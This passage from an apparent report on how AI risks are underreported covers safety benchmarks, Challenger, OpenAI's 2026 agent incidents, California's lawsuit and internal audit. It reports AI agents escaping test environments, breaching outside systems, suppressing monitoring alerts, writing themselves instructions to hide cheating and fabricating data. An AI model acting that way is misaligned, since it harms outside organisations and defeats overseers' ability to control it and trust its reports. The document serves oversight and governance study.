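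METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught so much open misbehaviour and that OpenAI had shared the incidents. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. In that case, finding no failures would be a reason to investigate further.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

A trial can also support two opposite headlines. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work that goes into making a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only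 the internet.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, so someone in a hurry might write that AI doesn't help novices make viruses.

But only nine people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

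Because of this, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made participants about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a fall of about a quarter and more than a doubling, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Someone who wanted to raise the alarm could leave out both facts and write that AI makes novices 40% more successful.

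Whether participants with AI did significantly better at growing cells in a dish depended on whom Hong and colleagues counted. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues reported both results and had registered their main measure in advance. After the study had ended, they also lowered the threshold for success in the virus task to a fifth of its original level, but they did so before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen a threshold to favour either group.

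An honest summary would be longer than either headline: "Access to mid-2025 models did not measurably help novices complete the core tasks, but so few people completed them that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. A later analysis suggests a modest benefit on a typical task, but is also compatible with no benefit. The trial does not show what skilled users or newer models could do." Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. Many participants got little out of the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for analysis.

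### Safetywashing

A developer can also make a safety claim by reporting a higher score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such scores measure safety or only a model's general ability. It uses its title to mean presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

They calculated a single capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score places each model on the one scale along which the models differ most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical. They treated correlations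 below 40% as low.

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A developer could raise both scores just by training a larger model. Most of the bias benchmarks, and those that test resistance to attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, had low or negative correlations. The correlation was −87.5% on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, where a higher score meant less dangerous knowledge, so more capable models generally did worse.

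A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit whatever the cause. But the improvement would probably have happened anyway, and it may come with more dangerous knowledge, so it can't show that the model is safer overall. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone introducing a safety benchmark report its correlation with general capability, and that developers claim better safety only when it has improved by more than capability alone would explain.

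Their numbers describe models available in 2024 and may no longer hold, which is why they called for regular reassessment. METR's later experience with GPT-5.6 Sol fits their warning that greater capability doesn't improve every kind of behaviour, but it concerns only one model.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

A record of success in use can mislead in the same way as a clean test. NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to keep hot gas inside one of its booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

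Hot gas had already damaged the Shuttle's seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, describes how officials took each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. On one flight, gas had eroded a seal a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut through a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor at all.

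He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. But the shuttle had previously flown only 24 times without such a loss, which by the rule of three is compatible with a failure rate as high as about one flight in eight. Supporting the managers' estimate would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

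Feynman found similar drift in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's blades, NASA began to count only a blade that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. NASA argued that inspectors could replace cracked blades before they broke. Feynman accepted this might be true, but asked how anyone knew cracks always grew slowly enough for that.

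In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) calls such drift the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a rule or expected standard comes to seem normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each time a seal came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage and judged it an "acceptable risk". The next successful flight turned that judgement into a precedent, and over the years they accepted more and more damage.

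Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct, as the commission's report had suggested, and concluded that the cause was a mistake. Some actions that looked like rule violations had followed NASA's procedures. For example, a manager who "waived" a launch constraint had completed a formal extra review. She also rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because staff believed their analysis showed the flights were safe. The engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves prepared the charts that described earlier damage as acceptable.

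The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Engineers and managers could agree that the seals were acceptable and still disagree widely about the risk of the shuttle as a whole, and Feynman allowed that managers might have sincerely believed their estimate. The difference still matters for prevention. If managers had knowingly gambled, more honest ones might have stopped the launch. But if Vaughan is right, honest people who follow procedure can also approve an unsafe launch, so someone has to compare today's standard with the original one.

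Summaries made the drift harder to see. Vaughan describes how NASA's pre-launch reviews began with all-day arguments and thick packages of engineering charts. By the final review, these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, without the contradictory data.

An AI company could drift in the same way. Suppose it releases the model that gave usable help in 12 of 400 attempts, and no attack follows. The next model gives usable help in 20 of 400, and the risk assessment describes this as slightly above a level the company has already accepted. A few releases later the figure is 60, though each increase looked small. Months without a known attack are weaker evidence than safe landings, because NASA could inspect the seals after a flight, while a developer may never learn what somebody did with its model's help.

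### The case for simple summaries

Summaries have to leave things out, and a long list of caveats can hide the important one. But a summary that an executive can read aloud in about ten seconds can still include the main limits: "The model gave no usable help in 300 single-message requests. The true rate for such requests could be as high as 1%, and we have not tested long conversations."

Cautious wording can also mislead. A warning that the model "could fail 10,000 times in a million uses" gives the upper end of the range consistent with the test but omits that zero failures is equally compatible with the data. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can make unobserved side effects seem more common than they are. If every report warns that a disaster "cannot be ruled out", the board can't tell a worrying model from an ordinary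 one.

Other knowledge about a model can also justify more confidence than the number of runs alone. If the model does badly on basic biology questions even with strong elicitation, 300 clean runs are more convincing than they would be for a model that outperforms experts. How much evidence is enough also depends on how the model will be used. For a customer service chatbot whose worst likely failure is a rude reply, 300 clean runs may be plenty. But a model that gave usable help with a pathogen to one in every hundred people who asked would be far too dangerous to release.

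## What is known about underreporting at AI companies?

Outsiders rarely see what staff at AI companies tell executives, so they have to rely on public incidents, leaked messages, anonymous employees, a lawsuit and the companies' own disclosures. Most of this evidence dates from 2026 and concerns OpenAI.

In several known cases, a company told the public about a problem late, or executives heard a warning and didn't act on it. Much less is known about staff who saw a risk and kept it from their superiors.

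### When companies disclosed their incidents

In 2026, several AI companies learned that their agents had reached external computer systems during training or testing. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victim or the public | Who prompted the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
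| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | July 21 | Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| Australian government websites (OpenAI) | June 2026, according to California | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | From May 2026 | June, according to outside researchers | September 5 | The researchers and Reuters |
| Files uploaded to public websites (OpenAI) | October 2025 and April 2026 | Unclear | September 16, 2026 | OpenAI, when it published a disclosure framework |
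| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | After the event, exact date unclear | July 30 | Unclear |
| Escape from a test environment (Google) | Unclear | After the event, exact date unclear | By September 29, 2026 | Unclear |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI took a week to find out. Its technical report of August 2026 dates the discovery to July 20, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

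OpenAI staff had an earlier chance to notice. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* reports that agents had caused an outage of an internal system before the attack. Security researchers at OpenAI investigated, fixed the flaw and resumed the tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that the researchers had failed to grasp the wider implications. Of the incidents in the table, this comes closest to a warning that failed to reach management. But if the researchers told their superiors about an outage they had fixed, they reported what they believed. It would count as underreporting only if they had reason to look further and could have done so, but didn't.

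The clearest case of late disclosure to the public involves DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents began posting there in May. Outside researchers found the posts in late August, Reuters reported them on September 4, and OpenAI confirmed its role a day later. The researchers think OpenAI had known since June, when the site received visits from internet addresses associated with the company. The agents posted far less after that month. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew about the posts for at least nine weeks before acknowledging them publicly.

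There may also have been a delay inside the company. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, a summary of the Reuters report, says OpenAI officials learned of the wiki "weeks earlier". If employees visited the site in June and officials heard about it only in August, the finding took up to two months to reach them. But "weeks earlier" could also mean June, and the employees may not have understood what they saw on the site.

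According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the wiki activity because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI also denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Its reason for not disclosing the activity may be sincere, but it shows that disclosure can depend on how staff classify an event. Readers of OpenAI's earlier research on misbehaving agents would not have learned from it that agents had taken over somebody's website.

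The other rows are harder to judge, because a long gap between an event and its disclosure may mean that a company delayed disclosing a finding, or that it took months to find anything. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches more than three months after the tests began, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). But the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta happened without the companies' knowledge, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation from September 2026.

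IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the month when OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data from the Australian websites, but not when OpenAI discovered it. An OpenAI spokesperson said in October that the company had notified affected organisations. The two file uploads were minor by comparison, but the public heard about them roughly eleven and five months after they happened. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* gives dates for both uploads, but not for when staff first noticed them.

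### Warnings that reached executives

The New York Times investigation has the best evidence so far of launch pressure at an AI company. Months before July, two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The newspaper saw the employees' messages, so this evidence is stronger than the anonymous worker's account in the Gladstone report.

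These two employees described the risk to people who could have stopped the tests, so they didn't underreport it. Those people decided to carry on. Underreporting could still have happened one level higher, if the executives told the board that testing was under control and left out the warning. The investigation doesn't cover what the board heard.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development.

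Other warnings did reach the board. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and directors, in some cases before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo arguing that China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had hacked into the company and taken details about GPT-4.

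Most of these warnings were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology rather than what its models might do. In one complaint directly relevant to the July attack, three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools and didn't always check whether the changes had made them less secure. Skipping such reviews could be a form of underreporting, in which risks go unreported because no one looks for them.

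OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly, invests heavily in security, and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores of code. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann said that recent actions "show that program doing its job". One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

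One outside warning to OpenAI stalled before it reached people with the authority to act on it. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. They reported it to OpenAI's bug bounty programme. According to one of them, Patrick Wardle, the report languished there until he contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. They responded quickly and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but a researcher without friends there might have given up.

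Stuckey had received another report less warmly. In July, the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems, and he wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts that such a reaction could also discourage staff from reporting problems. Staff have more to lose than Hacktron's researchers, whom OpenAI didn't employ.

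### California's complaint against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes them but has not yet proved them.

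Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. He also alleges that it removed protections from experimental models while telling the public that it tested them under strict control and constant oversight.

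According to Bonta, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Somebody may have seen the signs and either kept them back or passed them to people who did nothing, or OpenAI's monitoring may have been too weak to produce anything to report.

Bonta also says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The company knew about the cases by the time it gave the number, but the total isn't enough to tell how serious they were, when staff noticed each one, or how many were reported to an executive. Bonta says the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew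 of.

Much of the evidence he cites comes from OpenAI. Besides the 80 cases, he uses the company's statement that it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also points to later discoveries, including that agents had gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. He quotes current and former employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". According to the Associated Press, he also cites two OpenAI publications. In October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

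The complaint contains less about what staff told their superiors. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. That list includes no internal emails or test reports. If the case goes forward and a court orders OpenAI to hand over such documents, they could become the best evidence yet on reporting inside a frontier developer.

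California wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. It might count violations differently, for instance by the number of people OpenAI misled. Even so, giving up profits and adding safeguards would probably matter more to the company.

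Pusateri answered that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a disclosure framework, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. When the state sued, IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on any of the claims.

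### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, repeated the report and added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

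The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Dent (2026) gave the same account in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, but he relied on the Financial Times, so his article doesn't independently confirm the report.

Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin argued that no single team now saw all the risks, so those that cut across departments could be missed, as the IIA's bulletin warned. Jain can still combine the leaders' reports if every leader reports to her fully. A reorganisation like this doesn't show that anyone reported less, but it does make risk oversight depend more on one executive.

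### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After the wiki became public, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. Existing rules didn't clearly require OpenAI to report this one. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit either category neatly.

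OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on September 16. Misalignment here means that a model behaves in ways that conflict with its intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

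| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, may affect other organisations | None |

OpenAI said it would have put the Hugging Face incident on the large investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The wiki incident would probably have gone there too, since it also affected an outside organisation. The cases that matter most to other people are therefore likely to have no deadline. Details published too early could help other attackers or turn out to be wrong, but the company could still set a deadline for a short first notice.

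OpenAI also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company had often waited until it could collect several cases in one report or add them to the documents it publishes with a new model. Under the new rules, it can publish a case before it has fully solved the problem. This removes a common excuse for delaying both public reports and researchers' reports to their managers.

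OpenAI's framework also helps upward reporting by giving employees a fixed place to take a finding. Its weakness is that the company's own safety and alignment leaders decide what to investigate further and what to publish. An employee who flags a case can ask OpenAI to disclose it but can't require it to. Someone independent of those leaders could check their decisions by comparing every flagged case with what OpenAI later published and asking why any were left out.

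### Evidence that reporting works

OpenAI released six reports with the framework, and several are embarrassing. In one case, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore the company's rules and hide its cheating. In another, a model made up earnings figures and presented them as real data. OpenAI's head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said the company didn't believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed". A company that wanted only to protect its image would have published something milder. Anthropic was similarly candid in 2024, when it admitted that some of its own tests had been weak.

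Disclosures can still be selective. OpenAI said the six cases were an initial set and didn't reflect the full range or severity of the incidents the framework covers. It also published them twelve days after the Reuters report on the wiki, when it had a strong reason to appear open. Two months later, Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it, and other companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, or to write less down.

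OpenAI has also paused training of its most advanced models because of what its staff found. A model got past new safeguards and gained access to the internet, and a review then found other cases that the company had missed. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the incident that triggered the pause to September 20. OpenAI had disclosed it by September 25, much faster than it disclosed the wiki.

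On September 28, OpenAI went further and said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. It had planned to release the model in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In this case, the researchers' concerns reached people who could stop the release.

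Months earlier, executives at the same company had rejected a warning about monitoring because they wanted to release models on time. But by September, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, the federal government and the press were watching, and a similar failure after release could have done the company far more damage. The researchers may have reported more fully than their colleagues had in the spring, or the executives may have found the same kind of report harder to refuse.

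### What the record leaves out

The known cases are a biased sample of what happens at AI companies. Outsiders found the wiki because they were looking for signs of unauthorised agents and the agents had posted on a public site. When a researcher leaves 12 transcripts out of a summary, there is no public trace for outsiders to find.

Companies that disclose more look worse. If two developers each have 50 incidents in a year, and one publishes 40 while the other publishes five, the more open company appears eight times as dangerous on the public record. According to the New York Times, OpenAI had the largest known number of troubling incidents. This could reflect worse practices, closer scrutiny, more disclosure or some combination. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, told the newspaper that OpenAI seemed to have had "very bad security", but that other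 companies were not much better.

Journalists mostly hear from people who raised a concern and felt ignored. People who kept quiet have little reason to call a reporter and admit it, which may be why the public record contains many rejected warnings but few cases of silence. This makes underreporting look rarer than it is. The record also leaves out faults that a researcher reports and a manager quickly fixes, because nobody outside the company hears of them, and this makes companies look worse at handling reports than they are.

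Many of the sources also have something at stake. Bonta is trying to win a lawsuit, the New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI has customers and future investors to reassure. Their claims are still worth considering, especially where journalists saw the messages themselves, but facts that both sides accept deserve the most weight. OpenAI doesn't dispute that it learned of the July attack from outside, or that it knew about the wiki before Reuters reported it.

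Nobody has measured how much risk goes unreported inside AI companies. The count of 80 losses of control doesn't show how many of them staff reported upward, and OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. The 60% figure for biased reports in software projects can't be used as an estimate of underreporting at AI companies. Measuring it would require drawing a random sample of raw test results, independently judging which ones contained a worrying finding, and counting how many of those findings reached the executives and the board. Whoever did this would need both the transcripts and the board's papers, and AI companies rarely give outsiders access to either.

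## What makes internal audit independent, and does it work?

Internal auditors are among the few people who could read both the raw test results and the board's papers. But they work for the company, so they face many of the pressures that lead researchers and managers to soften bad news. An auditor whose budget and career depend on an executive has good reason to understate that executive's mistakes. The profession tries to remove these pressures with rules on who hires the chief auditor, who hears the findings and what evidence auditors may see.

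### The independence rules

The current rules are in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). The standards took effect on January 9, 2025, and replaced the 2017 version, according to Grant Thornton's guide for chief auditors, *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). Six of the rules matter most for independence.

| Rule | Pressure it removes |
|---|---|
| The board approves the audit team's charter, plan and budget | An executive can't put model testing off limits or leave the team too poor to examine it |
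| The board authorises the chief auditor's appointment and removal | An executive can't fire the chief auditor over an unwelcome finding |
| The chief auditor reports to the board on substance and to an executive only on administration | An executive can't hold a finding back |
| Auditors have unrestricted access to the people and records they need | Managers can't choose which evidence the auditors see |
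| The chief auditor meets directors without executives present | The chief auditor doesn't have to criticise executives to their faces |
| Auditors don't assess work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months | Auditors have less reason to defend their own past decisions |

The charter sets out the team's task, scope and place in the company. The chief auditor drafts it and discusses it with executives before the board approves it. If a head of research later says that model testing is too technical for auditors, the chief auditor can point to the charter. An attempt to narrow the approved scope counts as a possible threat to independence, and the chief auditor must report such threats to the board at least once a year.

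Pay is a weak point in internal audit's independence. The board authorises the chief auditor's appointment and removal, but it only advises senior management on the auditor's pay and performance reviews. A chief auditor who embarrasses the chief executive is therefore hard to fire but might still get a smaller bonus. A board could close this gap by setting the pay itself.

The Institute of Internal Auditors also warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, the revenue growth of the unit under audit, or the number of findings. Pay based on the number of findings would reward auditors for exaggerating. Auditors' investments can create a conflict of interest too. At a frontier developer, these could include shares in the company, which might lose value if a finding delayed a release.

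The chief auditor's administrative boss approves things like the auditor's expenses. The standards recommend the chief executive for this role, because a lower-ranking executive may run something the team has to audit. For example, if the chief auditor reported administratively to the head of research, the person approving the auditor's expenses would also be responsible for the safety tests the auditor examined.

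Managers can obstruct an audit simply by delivering information slowly, which the standards count as interference. If auditors ask for the 12 transcripts nine days before a release and get them two weeks later, the transcripts arrive too late to affect the decision. Some limits on access are easier to justify, because a stolen model or a detailed pathogen result could be dangerous. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company could show its most sensitive material only to its own auditors, or even to the chief auditor alone, and not to outside specialists.

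The chief auditor should meet privately with directors at least once a year, and the standards describe quarterly meetings as leading practice. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, a chief auditor who met privately with directors once a year would miss the chance to do so before most releases. The standards also expect the chief auditor to have contact with the board between its official meetings.

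Auditors can underreport as well. The standards list minimising, concealing or omitting findings as conduct that discredits the profession. But most of the structural protections cover the chief auditor, while junior auditors depend on the chief auditor for assignments and promotion. If the chief auditor dislikes bad news, the audit team may drop a finding before any executive tries to suppress it.

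### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Developers can predict how a model's overall performance will improve with more data and computing power, but Schuett argues that particular abilities can appear suddenly, and that some go unnoticed until long after release. He acknowledges that other researchers doubt abilities emerge this abruptly. His argument also works on the weaker premise that developers can't test for every relevant ability and so will miss some.

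His next two premises concern what happens after a mistake. The first is that users can often talk a released model out of its safety rules, and people who retrain it can remove them altogether. The second is that models spread. A developer may publish a model, thieves may steal it, and other groups often reproduce a popular one within one or two years. A developer can't take back a model it has published. If these premises are right, it is much better to find a flaw in the risk assessment before release than after.

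Schuett argues that such flaws are likely. Many AI risks have no precedent, so developers have little historical data and must rely on forecasts. Their methods look much less developed than those of the nuclear and aviation industries. He also found no sign of internal audit at any frontier developer. He concludes that some flaws will stay hidden unless somebody deliberately looks for them, and that internal audit is an established way to do this.

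Schuett expects three benefits. Auditors could find weak practices, such as a dangerous ability that nobody tests for or a safety framework that staff follow only superficially. They could give directors an account of the company's risks that doesn't come from the executives. They could also hear from employees who don't trust their managers with a concern, although he accepts that this isn't a typical task for internal audit.

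Most of the premises support careful checking, but not necessarily by internal auditors. A developer could accept all of them and decide to pay for more outside testing instead. The case for internal audit in particular depends on auditors having both a safety team's access to the evidence and much of an outsider's independence. If they lose that independence in practice, they are little more than a second safety team that knows less about AI.

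Schuett concedes that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors and that every audit team has to keep working to stay independent, so he treats outside auditors as an important complement to internal audit. He also concedes that internal audit adds friction and that its value depends mainly on the auditors' ability and willingness. He doesn't think these limits outweigh the benefits, and he calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient.

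Auditors compare what a company does with some standard of good practice, and Schuett concedes that such standards are still emerging for frontier AI. He adds that any audit method might quickly go out of date. The lack of settled standards is a more serious problem than it first appears. An auditor can confirm that the team in the pathogen case ran every test its framework required, but it is harder to say whether those were the right tests when experts disagree about that.

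### Do enough auditors understand frontier models?

Few people know both internal auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, because each approach has weaknesses.

Gomez and colleagues separate three levels of audit, which makes the shortage look more manageable. The first checks whether a test of a model's dangerous abilities is valid, and it requires AI specialists, who are scarce. The second checks whether the company can detect misuse or protect a model from theft, and it relies largely on ordinary IT audit skills. The third checks who may approve a release and whether they received the right information, mostly through interviews and documents. A new audit team could start with the second and third.

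The audits that are easiest to staff can miss the most important faults. An auditor with no technical background could confirm that the right committee had approved the pathogen result, but might not realise that giving the model only one try at each question made the result look better than it was. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour a mixed arrangement, in which the company employs a chief auditor and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit team to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

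Recruiting from the company's own safety team would be quicker, but it conflicts with the 12-month rule. With major releases about 110 days apart, a biology tester who joined the audit team could not audit biology testing for about three releases. The tester could still audit other work, such as cybersecurity tests. In a small company, though, the people who know most about a test will often be the ones who designed it.

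### Box-ticking and delay

Auditors may check that documents exist without finding out whether the work behind them was any good. When attackers broke into the systems of Equifax, an American credit reporting company, in 2017, the company had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, so an audit of the paperwork could have found nothing wrong. According to Gomez and colleagues, investigators later found that the attackers had used weaknesses the company knew about but had not repaired.

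The same could happen with a safety framework. Schuett notes that pausing a model's development would be extremely costly, so staff have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate. He suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents, but this helps only if they are willing to challenge what they hear. Schuett also acknowledges the concern that organisations care more about being seen to have an audit than about its substance, and he himself tells developers that the first to set up an audit team would get most of the publicity benefits.

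Thorough audits take time. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and that fixing them and repeating the assessment could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might have served the company as well as the public. As an example of the cost of rushing, he cites a 9% fall in the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which erased about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But nobody knows whether auditors would have caught those mistakes, and competitors may gain from a company's delay.

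How much an audit slows a company depends on what the audit covers. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. That is up to half the time between major releases, so waiting for one before every release would slow a developer considerably. Auditing the testing process between releases would interfere less. If auditors find in March that the biology team gives models only one try at each question, the team can change its method before it tests the next model in June, and the company doesn't have to delay anything.

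### False comfort

An audit can leave directors worse informed if they trust it too much. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's safety testing has a serious flaw. The directors believe that an audit would find and report such a flaw 80% of the time, and that auditors never report a flaw that isn't there. After a clean report, they would put the chance of a flaw at

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

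Now suppose the auditors avoided the most sensitive tests and would have reported the flaw only 10% of the time. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is then about 18%. The audit has given the directors almost no evidence, yet they think the risk is about a quarter of its real size.

Risks can also change after an honest audit. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people using its models for cyberattacks were still closely directing the operations. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An accurate audit of the company's cyber safeguards, finished in August, could have left directors overconfident by the end of the year.

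### Wells Fargo

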